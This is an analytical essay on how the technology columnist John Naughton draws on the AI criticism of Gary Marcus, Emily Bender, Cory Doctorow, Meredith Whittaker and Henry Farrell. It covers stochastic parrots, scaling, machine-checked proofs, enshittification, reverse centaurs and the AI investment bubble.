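# John Naughton and five critics of AI: Gary Marcus, Emily Bender, Cory Doctorow, Meredith Whittaker and Henry Farrell

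## Who John Naughton is and how he uses other critics' work

John Naughton is an Irish academic and journalist who writes about technology for the British Sunday newspaper *The Observer* and on his blog, Memex 1.1. Artificial intelligence has become one of his main subjects, and he often discusses it through other people's criticism. Five critics of AI have concerns similar to his: the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the linguist Emily Bender, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, and the political scientist Henry Farrell. They disagree on important points, and Naughton draws on some of them far more visibly than on others.

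### Career and outlets

Naughton began as an electrical engineer working on systems modelling. He joined the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, in 1972 and retired in 2011 as professor of the public understanding of technology. He is also a senior research fellow at CRASSH, a humanities centre at Cambridge, where, according to CRASSH's *John Naughton*, he co-directed research projects on conspiracy and democracy and on technology and democracy. He co-founded the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy there in 2020, and he runs a fellowship programme for journalists at Wolfson College. The biography on his blog also lists him as an investor in technology start-ups, so he criticises the industry without rejecting it altogether.

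Naughton has been a journalist for as long as he has been an academic. "I've a foot in both graves," he told the University of Cambridge, borrowing the line from an earlier *Observer* columnist, Conor Cruise O'Brien. He was the paper's television critic from 1987 to 1995, then began writing about the internet. *Sex and drugs and serious thought* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of his first book about the internet, described his column as alternating between wonder at the new medium and scorn for people who thought they could exploit or dominate it. His targets then included the British home secretary, Jack Straw, over a bill that could have meant jail for anyone who lost the key to their encrypted files.

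That first book, *A Brief History of the Future* (2000), is a history of the internet. The second, *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg* (2012), compares the internet to the printing press. Naughton made the same comparison in an interview, *The State of Informed Bewilderment*, where he said that humanity had been through one transformation of its information environment before, starting with Gutenberg in 1455, and that the social consequences took centuries to play out. He reads older critics of technology with the same long view. In the blog edition of *Monday 1 December, 2025*, he remembered interviewing the Irish politician Michael D. Higgins thirty years earlier and talking for hours about Neil Postman, Lewis Mumford and Marshall McLuhan, who all wrote about how machines and media affect society.

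The blog is named after the memex, a system of linked documents that the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined long before the Web. Naughton has blogged since the Web's early days. In March 2020, confined to his house by the pandemic, he also started sending the blog out as a daily email newsletter. He later cut it to five days a week. In the run of entries ending with *Monday 26 June, 2023*, he told readers he was cutting it to three because he was starting a long writing project. Most editions include a photograph, a quotation, a piece of music, a "Long Read of the Day", an extract from his latest column, and a few short notes headed "My commonplace booklet".

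### Language models and the turn to AI

When Naughton and the five critics argue about AI, they mostly mean language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might follow. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that did follow and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In lecture slides on the University of Washington site, Bender says the training text runs to trillions of words, most of it undocumented.

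To write something, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. A chatbot needs a further stage of training, in which people write or rate sample answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. Nothing in the basic procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so it can produce false statements, known as "hallucinations", as well as true ones. But you can't tell from this procedure alone how much a model can do. In April 2026 Naughton passed on the news that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software.

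OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Language models already existed, but a free one that anybody could talk to was new to most people. Naughton wrote in an *Observer* piece on metaphors for AI that it was the first AI most people encountered, and it remains what most of them mean by "AI", much as "googling" came to mean searching. He had spent two decades writing about internet companies, and when he turned to AI, several of the firms and his main question about them were the same. In the edition of *Wednesday 29 October, 2025*, he reminded readers that AI companies are corporations whose shareholders expect a return.

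Naughton wrote about AI before ChatGPT appeared, and he kept writing about other subjects afterwards. In the summer of 2017 he was already writing about automation, and he posted *Despite the hype, AI is stuck*, a short endorsement of an essay by Marcus. Three of the five Long Reads he chose between 13 April 2023 and the edition of *Wednesday 19 April, 2023* dealt with machines that generate text, but his *Observer* column that week was about Elon Musk and Twitter, and in June he wrote about Reddit's charges and Robert F. Kennedy Jr's return to Instagram. His blog seems to have turned to AI before his column, which had followed by the spring of 2026. Of three *Observer* pieces he linked to in the week before *Monday 13 April, 2026* and on that day, two were about AI, and the third was about the British media regulator and Musk. Later that year he wrote columns on the AI-aided claims swamping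 employment tribunals, which he reprinted on *Wednesday 19 August, 2026*, and on women's distrust of AI, on *Monday 19 October, 2026*.

### Borrowing in the column, quoting on the blog

In his column, Naughton often applies an idea from something he has read to the week's news. In January 2024 he began with an article in *The Economist* about why tractors were slow to transform farming. According to the article, the early ones weren't much use, labour markets had to change first, and farms had to reorganise around the machine. Naughton argued that any changes AI brings will also come more slowly than its promoters expect, except perhaps in computer programming. In October 2025 he used John Kenneth Galbraith's book on the crash of 1929 to discuss the AI investment boom. He had used Doctorow's word "enshittification" in a similar way in March 2023, in a column on the decline of Google and Amazon.

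Naughton is responsible for how he applies borrowed ideas like this one. He took the example of tractors from *The Economist*, but he made the forecast about AI himself.

The Long Read of the Day requires much less of him. He names a piece, says a little about its author, quotes one or more paragraphs, and ends with something like "Do read it". Sometimes he plainly endorses the argument. When the business academic Scott Galloway argued in 2023 that AI executives were talking up the end of the world to win attention and keep out competitors, Naughton commented, "Spot on." At other times he says little about whether he agrees. In April 2026 he recommended an essay by the writer Margaret Heffernan against handing one's thinking over to AI, but the only view he said he shared was her opinion of Microsoft's software. A Long Read is therefore good evidence that Naughton thought a piece was worth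 his readers' time, but weaker evidence that he accepts its argument.

He said in October 2025 that he generally keeps the slot for other people's work, but he makes exceptions. He had used it for his own column on the AI boom nine days earlier, and he used it for his tribunal and women-and-AI columns in 2026.

The short notes can be more revealing, because in them he sometimes has to choose between people he respects. In January 2024 Marcus disagreed with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor over whether AI companies could easily stop their models reproducing copyrighted work. Naughton sided with Marcus, while noting that the other two are usually sceptical and well informed. He also listens to people other than the critics, such as Simon Willison, a programmer who uses language models heavily and writes about them with some enthusiasm. When Anthropic withheld Mythos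 from the public, saying it was too good at hacking, Naughton first thought the company might be hyping its product. He changed his mind after reading Willison, whom he calls "my go-to guru in these matters", and told his readers that the model was a big deal.

### "Whom God Preserve"

On his blog, Naughton adds "Whom God Preserve" in brackets after certain names. He used it for Doctorow on 31 January 2024 and 28 November 2025, and for Farrell on 26 November 2025. The technology journalist Charles Arthur and the essayist Helen Beetham, both of whom he has recommended for warnings about AI, have it too, but the phrase doesn't necessarily identify a school of AI critics.

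But the blogger Jason Kottke received it for a post about a Japanese word for having enough. A reader, Anne Kirkman, received it for a letter about once seeing Bobby Kennedy in Oxford, and in the edition of *Friday 25 April, 2025*, Philip King received it for reminding Naughton of a band. It also appeared above an email from the film-maker Sheila Hayman that partly praised language models. She thought that because they don't know their limits, they might stumble on ideas she would not have had herself.

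The lack of a blessing means just as little. Naughton called Farrell's essay on ChatGPT "remarkable" in January 2024 without adding one. He also left it off for Willison and for the software developer Dave Winer, "the great Dave Winer", who gave him the idea for the newsletter. The blessing looks like a mark of esteem or affection, perhaps one he uses more readily with people he knows (he says Doctorow is one of the cleverest people he knows). It doesn't show whether he agrees with them on AI.

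### The five critics

Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, according to Lawfare's *Gary Marcus*. He mainly argues that programs that learn statistical patterns from data lack a dependable model of the world. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, he told Hoffmann that language models had reached "a point of diminishing returns".

Emily Bender works at the University of Washington and has a doctorate in linguistics from Stanford. She and her co-authors coined "stochastic parrot", a well-known pejorative term for a language model. It describes a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to what they mean.

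Cory Doctorow writes science fiction and journalism and advises the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online. He coined "enshittification" for the way platforms first serve their users, then serve business customers at the users' expense, and finally serve only themselves. Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026) interviewed him in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* about his book on AI, which mainly covers the investment bubble and what happens to work.

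Meredith Whittaker spent more than a decade at Google and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre, before she became president of Signal, according to EPIC's *Meredith Whittaker*. She treats AI as an outgrowth of the surveillance business. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* reports her warning about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves and need access to a person's messages, calendar and credit card to do it.

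Henry Farrell is a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. In *HenryFarrellBot*, the economist Brad DeLong (2024) noted a talk Farrell gave at Harvard on language models as "cultural technologies". In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that people should stop picturing these models as intelligent agents and see them as a new way of using information that other humans have gathered, like writing, print and internet search before them.

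### How often he cites them

Nobody appears to have published a count of Naughton's citations, so the claim that he cites these five critics most often is an impression. The tally below covers six periods of the blog between April 2023 and April 2026, each one to three weeks long, plus the 2017 post on Marcus and a 2021 column. This is a small sample of such an old blog, and a longer search would very likely raise the numbers.

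| Critic | Dated mentions | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell | 3 | Long Read, 12 January 2024; comment on another writer's essay, 26 November 2025; a phrase of his introducing a column, 13 April 2026 |
| Doctorow | 2 | Long Reads, 31 January 2024 and 28 November 2025 |
| Marcus | 2 | Blog post, about the end of July 2017; short note, 26 January 2024 |
| Bender | 1 | *Observer* column, 13 March 2021 |
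| Whittaker | 0 | None |

The order of the first three means little, because one of Farrell's three mentions is just a borrowed phrase, "the AI Fight Club", while both of Doctorow's are long extracts that Naughton introduces warmly. Doctorow's influence also extends beyond the mentions of his name, since Naughton reprinted the "enshittification" column in October 2025 for readers who had asked whether it applied to AI.

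Counting names is unfair to Bender for a related reason. The one dated piece is a column on Google and AI ethics, which the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page about her best-known paper lists among the press coverage. But in January 2024 Naughton used the phrase "stochastic parrots" without naming her or explaining it, evidently expecting his readers to know it.

Whittaker is the main gap in the evidence that Naughton uses these critics' work. She once held a Minderoo chair at New York University, and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the Cambridge centre that Naughton helped to found, but this does not show that he has used her work. She belongs in this group because she and Naughton share a subject, the power that a few companies gain from other people's data. Where they agree, there is no reason yet to suppose that he got the idea from her.

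## Gary Marcus and Emily Bender on what language models cannot do

Marcus and Bender both think that language models write fluently without understanding what they write. Marcus wants machines that do understand and thinks the industry has settled on the wrong design. Bender thinks the problem starts with readers, who can't help imagining a mind behind fluent text. She also considers "artificial intelligence" a sales term. On this subject Naughton sounds more like Bender.

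### Marcus's case against scaling

Marcus traces his argument to a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to copy numbers written in binary. He used only even numbers for training. The networks could then copy some even numbers that were not in the training set, but they systematically failed on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the networks had never been trained on an example ending in 1. A child who understood "repeat what I say" would manage easily. Marcus told Hoffmann that such networks approximate a rule without learning it, and that they do well between their training examples but badly outside them.

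Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness on a far larger scale. They approximate how people use words extremely well, but they have no representation of what a man or a boat is. Given a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, they may produce something that looks like the standard solution but has an absurd step in the middle. He thinks they invent facts for the same reason, and that telling them not to hallucinate doesn't help.

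The industry's main hope was scaling, which means giving a model more data, computing power and parameters. Marcus attacked scaling in *Deep learning is hitting a wall*, a 2022 essay in Nautilus. A bigger model is trained on more text, so more questions resemble something in that text, but in his view the model still fails on questions that don't.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Marcus kept finding tasks that supposedly needed true intelligence, and a bigger model kept solving them a year or two later. Alexander had retried six questions that OpenAI's original 2020 GPT-3 got wrong, and a newer version answered four correctly. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus conceded that the odds of a right answer had gone up. But his collaborator Ernest Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only the old failures, so he couldn't have detected whether the newer version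 failed questions the original had got right. Davis also asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. It worked step by step and answered nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born.

Marcus had a good point about the cow, but Alexander had found a real difficulty. If Marcus can always look for new failures, no list of fixed ones can count against him. Marcus did say what would make him give up. If language models on their own ever became good at understanding the physical and psychological world, he wrote, "I can retire." In 2014 he had also proposed a test in which a machine watches a new film and explains why the characters acted as they did and which lines are funny.

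Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, logic or program code. He compares the two parts to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. His favourite example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he counts as a hybrid. He told Hoffmann that a machine that could watch something and work out how it operates would need more than this combination, but that a hybrid "might get us part of the way there".

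### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became Marcus's main evidence that year. They tested "reasoning models", language models that write out their working at length before they answer. They used four puzzles, including a river crossing and the Tower of Hanoi, because they could make each one harder a step at a time and check every move. On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but past a certain puzzle size both kinds of model found almost no correct solutions. Near that point the reasoning models also wrote less working, although they had room for more.

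In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* (2025), Marcus reported that leading models scored under 80 per cent with seven discs and almost never succeeded with eight. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead researcher on the study, told him that the models failed even when the team gave them the method. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had solved the puzzle with a conventional program in 1957.

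One objection is that the test measures how long a model can go without a slip. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and eight need 255, and a single slip ruins the answer. But a model that gets through 127 moves 80 per cent of the time, and slips no more often later on, should get through 255 about 64 per cent of the time. Marcus described a steeper fall than that, so slips alone don't explain it.

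Alex Lawsen raised more damaging objections within days of the study. He pointed out that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more moves than the models had room to write. Some of the river crossings were impossible, because six or more pairs can't get across under the rules in a boat that holds three, but Apple had marked the models as failing them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, the models wrote one.

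Marcus himself pointed out that many people also fail with eight discs. He answered that we invented computers to be reliable where people aren't. That is a fair demand to make of a product, but a person who loses track at move 200 still understands the puzzle, so losing track can't by itself show that a model doesn't understand it.

### Bender's octopus and the parrots

Bender's argument doesn't depend on finding mistakes in what models write. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict each person's replies well. One day it cuts the cable and answers one of them, A, in the other's place.

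The octopus can manage small talk. When A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can send back something like "great job", and A takes this for understanding. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language (its marks and sounds) cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language.

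A present-day chatbot will answer the question about the bear, since people have written a lot about bears. So the story is a poor guide to which questions a machine will fail to answer. The claim about meaning is harder to refute, but it's narrower than people often assume, because Bender and Koller limited it to training on form alone. People's ratings of a chatbot's answers during training carry some information about what the words mean to someone.

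*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* followed in 2021. Bender wrote it with Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and other colleagues. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". The phrase "stochastic parrots" became famous, but most of the paper is about harms that would matter even if the models understood language.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discussed the energy used by language models. It cited an estimate that training one large model, including the search for its best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. It asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which is threatened by rising seas, to suffer environmental harm from models that mostly serve English speakers.

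They also argued that a huge body of text isn't a fair sample of humanity. One OpenAI model had learned from pages that Reddit users linked to, and about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. Developers who filtered out pages containing "bad words" could also remove the writing of gay and transgender people who used those words about themselves.

They also complained that companies were gathering text faster than anyone could record what was in it, so nobody could say what a model had absorbed or find the source of a fault. They wanted smaller, carefully chosen collections. *Stochastic Parrots*, a piece in the London Review of Books, expressed doubt that this could happen in a field run by large, ruthless corporations. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over their paper. Naughton's 2021 column on Google appears on the University of Washington page under the headline "Google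 might ask questions about AI ethics, but it doesn't want answers".

The term "stochastic parrot" applies only to language models, and Bender's later work is about the broader term "AI". In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that this term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The researchers who introduced it in the 1950s needed a name that would cover several unrelated projects and appeal to a funder. Today the term includes programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, match photographs and produce text. Some share components, but she says they are separate systems built for separate purposes. Calling them all "AI" makes them look like one thing that can learn anything, and lets a persuasive chatbot lend credibility to, for example, software that supposedly identifies criminals from their faces.

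Bender thinks people find chatbots convincing because of how we read. We work out what somebody with certain beliefs must have been trying to tell us, rather than simply extracting a meaning from the words, and we do this by reflex even when there is nobody there. Joseph Weizenbaum discovered the effect in 1966 with ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she was talking to it.

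### Better AI or no such thing

Marcus hopes for AI that combines a good scientist's grasp of causes with a computer's speed and reliability, and in the Guardian he called it a myth that he was against AI. Bender's article quotes him as an example of the thinking she opposes. He wrote in the *New York Times* in 2015 that the heart is a biological pump and "the brain is a biological computer". She replies that this assumes what it needs to prove. People have also compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, a piano and telephone wiring, each time choosing the impressive technology of their day.

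If Bender is right about that, combining a language model with a logic program won't produce understanding either. Marcus would redirect the money to a different kind of research. Bender would have people ask what a particular system does, whose data and labour it uses, and who is responsible for its mistakes, instead of asking whether "AI" can do something.

### Naughton on humanising chatbots

Naughton adopted the comparison of language models to parrots early, in a column about the Google engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient, Memex's *Why is Google so alarmed by the prospect of a sentient machine?* He said that one group of critics had "memorably" given the models that name. His fullest statement came on 5 March 2023 in Memex's *Misplaced fears of an 'evil' ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done*. He wrote that humans had wanted to humanise computers ever since ELIZA, and that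 doing so with ChatGPT was more understandable but "still daft". He thought calling the machines intelligent required a "pretty impoverished conception of intelligence". He wanted people to worry about corporate grabs and environmental damage.

This is very close to Bender, down to the example, but that doesn't prove Naughton got it from her, because he has his own interest in Weizenbaum. In April 2026 he wrote that he had been thinking about Weizenbaum ever since ChatGPT appeared, and that he was rereading Weizenbaum's book on what computers should not do.

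By November 2025 Naughton was taking the habit more seriously. On the 10th he recommended an essay by Jasmine Sun on people's astonishing attachment to "these 'stochastic parrots'". On the 12th he said "Amen" to Dave Winer's demand that chatbots behave like computers and stop acting like friends. Bender makes a similar complaint about chatbots that call themselves "I". A week later he linked to his column on AI therapists, which discussed OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people.

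He also argues that humanising AI lets companies escape blame. In April 2026 he recommended an essay by Kevin T. Baker about the American bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Journalists and politicians had asked whether the chatbot Claude chose the target. According to Baker, the military had used a different system, Maven, and people had failed to correct a database that still listed the school as a military building. Naughton commented that people always blame the technology and never the corporations that develop and run it.

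Yet Naughton uses language models himself. On 14 November 2025 he said he had found it very helpful to write browser extensions that use language models to do tasks for him and speed up his work. A week later he used Google's Gemini to make a realistic picture of a man in a suit climbing the Eiffel Tower. This doesn't contradict Bender's definition of language models as stochastic parrots, since a tool can be useful without understanding anything, but it sets him apart from critics who treat the products as a con.

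His change of mind about Mythos is a bigger departure. He had suspected a stunt because OpenAI had once made a similar show of holding back early models. But Simon Willison, who wasn't surprised that old software had flaws, was struck by how tirelessly the newest models could find them, and thought this might warrant a huge investment of time and money. "For 'might' read 'will'," Naughton added. He didn't ask whether Mythos understood the code. He trusted a programmer who knew what such models could do, which was enough to judge the danger.

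### The proofs of autumn 2026

Marcus's reputation was high in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. In *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, he quoted a journalist who told him people online were calling the occasion "Gary Marcus Day". He fared much worse in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced with an internal model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

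Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), reported that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) wrote about it ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then had to explain the irony to angry readers.

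Marcus had told Hoffmann that generative AI doesn't work for the kind of formal reasoning that chess requires. That now looks wrong as a general claim about formal reasoning. His first response to OpenAI's proofs, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), was to complain that the company hadn't said whether its model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. The proofs might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or only a clever use of Lean in a subject where a computer can check the answers.

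Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean, which he counts as symbolic AI, and on Lean's library of over two million lines of mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing like it. He compared the result to the computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a success that didn't carry over to much else.

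This fits a claim Marcus was already making in 2025, that OpenAI had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", a phrase that a reader of his newsletter quoted with approval. He argued that models did better once companies let them write and run code. The mathematics gives him some support. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers had to be withdrawn over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that anyone had needed to retract. Mythos fits the pattern too, because an attack on a program either works or doesn't, which makes hackers' discoveries fairly easy to check.

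Still, a checker can reject a bad proof without being able to find a good one. In these cases language models did much of the work of finding the arguments, on problems whose solutions could not have been in their training text. Marcus used to say that language models break down on such problems. If any model that runs code or consults a checker counts as neurosymbolic, he can claim nearly every success of 2026, but he then has to give up much of what he said about the neural half.

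The evidence supports him better on invented facts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported in November 2026 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*) that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, gave a wrong answer to 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly, when it could have said that it didn't know. Leading models differ widely in how often they do this, so training may be able to reduce it. But a model that can help with research mathematics can evidently still make up ordinary facts.

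In her article, finished in January 2026 before the proofs, Bender suggests that people who see "reasoning" in a language model may be misreading a system that only predicts likely words. Such a misreading can explain why a chatbot seems wise or affectionate, but not why a proof passes Lean, which checks proofs mechanically, so the result doesn't depend on a reader's impression of the text. Her claim that the things called AI are separate, purpose-built systems has also become harder to defend, now that people use Claude both for conversation and for proving theorems. She could still hold that the models don't know what a prime number is, but people could no longer infer much from that about what the models can do.

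Bender's complaint about undocumented training has held up better. When Marcus went through OpenAI's October announcement, he found nothing about the model's design, its training or how often it had failed.

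## Cory Doctorow and Meredith Whittaker on the power of AI companies

Doctorow and Whittaker both ask what companies gain from selling AI and who loses from it. Doctorow started with the decline of internet platforms and later took up jobs and the stock market. Whittaker started inside Google and now runs a messaging service that AI agents could make much less private. Naughton has borrowed from Doctorow for years but doesn't seem to have borrowed from Whittaker, though his views are often close to hers.

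### How Facebook got worse

Doctorow doesn't mind people using "enshittification" for anything that deteriorates, but he also has a precise theory of it, which he illustrates with Facebook in *My McLuhan lecture on enshittification* (2024). When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, it promised not to spy on its users and to show them only what the people they followed had posted. Investors were funding it, so it could be generous to users. People joined because their friends were there, and then found it hard to leave because 200 friends will never agree on when to go and where.

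Once the users were stuck, Facebook courted business customers. It sold advertisers cheap, closely targeted ads based on the spying it had promised not to do. It gave publishers free traffic by showing their links to people who hadn't asked for them. Once those customers also depended on Facebook, it charged more for ads and did less about ad fraud. It hid publishers' posts unless they put more and more of each article on Facebook, and it filled users' feeds with ads and paid posts. The gains went to shareholders. Doctorow thinks this last stage is brittle, because the company leaves people barely enough reason to stay, and each person who leaves makes it easier for others to leave.

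Companies have always wanted to make more money from their customers, so Doctorow has to explain why so many platforms got worse together. He rules out the end of near-zero interest rates, since Facebook, Amazon and Google were deteriorating long before that. Instead he blames the loss of four checks:

- **Competition.** From the Reagan years on, governments treated monopoly as a sign of quality and let big companies buy their rivals. When Diapers.com refused to sell itself to Amazon, he says, Amazon spent $100 million selling nappies below cost until the company gave in.
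- **Regulation.** A handful of giants can agree on what to tell a government, and they have the money to keep telling it. Google and Facebook answer to the Irish privacy regulator, which handles fewer than 20 major cases a year. Its German counterpart handles more than 500.
- **Interoperability**, or making software work with another company's product without permission. Facebook once offered people a bot that logged into their old Myspace accounts and copied their messages across. Anyone who tried that on Facebook now would face its lawyers. An American law of 1998 also threatens people who break digital locks with up to five years in prison.
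- **Workers' bargaining power.** Programmers were scarce and many believed in their company's mission, so they could threaten to quit when managers told them to spoil a product. Mass layoffs have since made that threat weaker.

The dates don't fit Doctorow's account perfectly. Antitrust enforcement had been weak for two decades when Facebook was founded, and the law on digital locks also predates it. Doctorow can answer that it takes years of mergers to produce an industry of five companies. But then the lost checks explain how platforms got away with it better than they explain the timing.

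Naughton took up the word quickly. In *Users, advertisers*, his *Observer* column of 12 March 2023, he called Doctorow "the great tech critic" and said that platforms decay because their owners can change how they extract value and because they run two-sided markets, in which a platform stands between buyers and sellers and takes a growing share of what passes between them. This explanation closely follows an essay on TikTok that Doctorow had published that January. Naughton added his own view that the internet had been getting worse for at least 25 years and that people put up with it because they forget. His history is gloomier than Doctorow's, in which Facebook was still treating its users well in 2006.

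On 28 November 2025 Naughton recommended Doctorow's account of the failed antitrust case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, as background to his own column on the case. According to Doctorow, even the lax antitrust doctrine of the Reagan years prohibited a company from buying a rival in order to get a monopoly. Intentions are usually hard to prove, but Mark Zuckerberg had put his in writing: "It is better to buy than to compete." American and European regulators still allowed both purchases.

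Two weeks earlier, Naughton had passed on Dave Winer's complaint that he now found enshittification everywhere in AI. Winer's example was Amazon's Alexa, which had an annoying habit of offering him another version of a song it had just played. Doctorow used the word for companies that lock users in and then exploit them, which Amazon wasn't obviously doing here. Changing chatbots doesn't cut people off from their friends, as leaving a social network can, but an AI agent that held years of a person's messages and appointments would be much harder to leave.

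### Reverse centaurs

Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* takes its title from his distinction between two ways of working with a machine. In McGuirk's *Cory Doctorow* (2026), an interview in the magazine Red Pepper, Doctorow said that a centaur chooses to use a technology, such as a spell checker or a bicycle. A reverse centaur works as an accessory to a machine and does whatever the machine can't.

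Doctorow often uses radiology as an example. A hospital could buy software that gives a second opinion on every X-ray. Radiologists would look again whenever it disagreed with them, so the hospital would catch more tumours but spend more money. But AI companies have promised investors savings. To save money, the hospital would have to dismiss most of its radiologists and keep a few to approve the software's findings at speed. Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, quotes Doctorow's conclusion that the radiologist's real job is then "to take the blame for the AI's mistakes". People who only supervise a machine also get worse at noticing when it goes wrong. Doctorow thinks this is especially bad with AI, because a program that gives the most likely answer makes mistakes that closely resemble correct answers.

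In the book, Doctorow uses the same distinction to explain why people disagree so sharply about AI. *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Solove, 2026) quotes his bet that the people who find a tool worse than useless had it imposed on them, while the people who swear by it decided for themselves when to use it. Naughton, who writes his own browser extensions to make language models do what he wants, is a centaur, and so is Simon Willison, the programmer he trusts on these matters. This might be one reason they judge the tools less harshly than Doctorow judges the industry.

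### Why companies need the story

Doctorow argues that investors pay a large premium for shares in fast-growing companies, but a company that already dominates its market has little room left to grow. It therefore has to persuade investors that it will conquer another market. It helps if that market doesn't exist yet, because then nobody in it can contradict the company's forecast. He puts AI in a series of such growth stories that includes cryptocurrency and the metaverse.

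Doctorow argues that the AI story is about wages. In a speech quoted by Willison (2025), he said that your boss replaces you with an AI, keeps half your salary and gives the other half to the AI company. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he added that financiers have plenty of money and little expertise, so they love a technology that seems to let them spend money instead of relying on experts.

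In *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, Doctorow (2026) argued that investors can back AI without believing in it. He borrowed John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest in which you win by guessing whom the other judges will pick. A cynical investor only needs to think that a salesman can convince your boss that AI can do your job, and then to sell before everyone else does.

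Miessler objects that Doctorow has a weak grasp of what AI can do and where it is heading. The objection has become stronger since language models found thousands of security flaws and proved famous theorems. Doctorow says flatly that AI cannot do your job, and nobody can now say that about every job. Some of his argument still holds. An employer can use a machine that works well to cut wages or set a punishing pace, and a person who checks its output all day is still a reverse centaur. But his forecast that employers will regret the firings depends on the machines failing.

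Doctorow proposes strengthening workers' right to bargain collectively. He told Red Pepper that collective bargaining in the American film industry was the only thing that had ever stopped AI in creative work. He has little faith in copyright lawsuits against AI companies because, he says, forty years of stronger copyright have made media companies richer and artists poorer.

### What the bubble leaves behind

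In September 2025, after Doctorow lectured at Cornell University, a student asked whether he really meant that the AI bubble would burst and bring down the whole economy. "Yes, that's right," he replied. The student kept asking what anyone could do about it. Doctorow thought the crash was already inevitable, but he wanted people to puncture the bubble as soon as possible to limit the damage.

He gave his reasons in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025). He argued that AI companies lose more money with each new customer, unlike Amazon, which lost money at first but came closer to a profit with each one. He added that each generation of models costs far more than the last. Some of the investment was also circular. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, would invest in a data-centre company that spent the money on Nvidia's chips. The consultants Bain & Co had estimated that the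 industry would need $2 trillion in revenue by 2030 to make its investments pay. In October he put its revenue at $45 billion a year. Seven companies made up over 30 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a crash would also hit the pensions of people who had never chosen to invest in AI.

Some of his figures are questionable. In July 2026 he wrote on his blog that the industry had spent over $1.4 trillion, but he had told Red Pepper that this was what companies had committed to spend. He also wrote that tens of thousands of chips normally burn out in a single 54-day training run. The figure of 54 days seems to come from Meta's training of Llama 3, which used about 16,000 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions, so most of the chips evidently survived.

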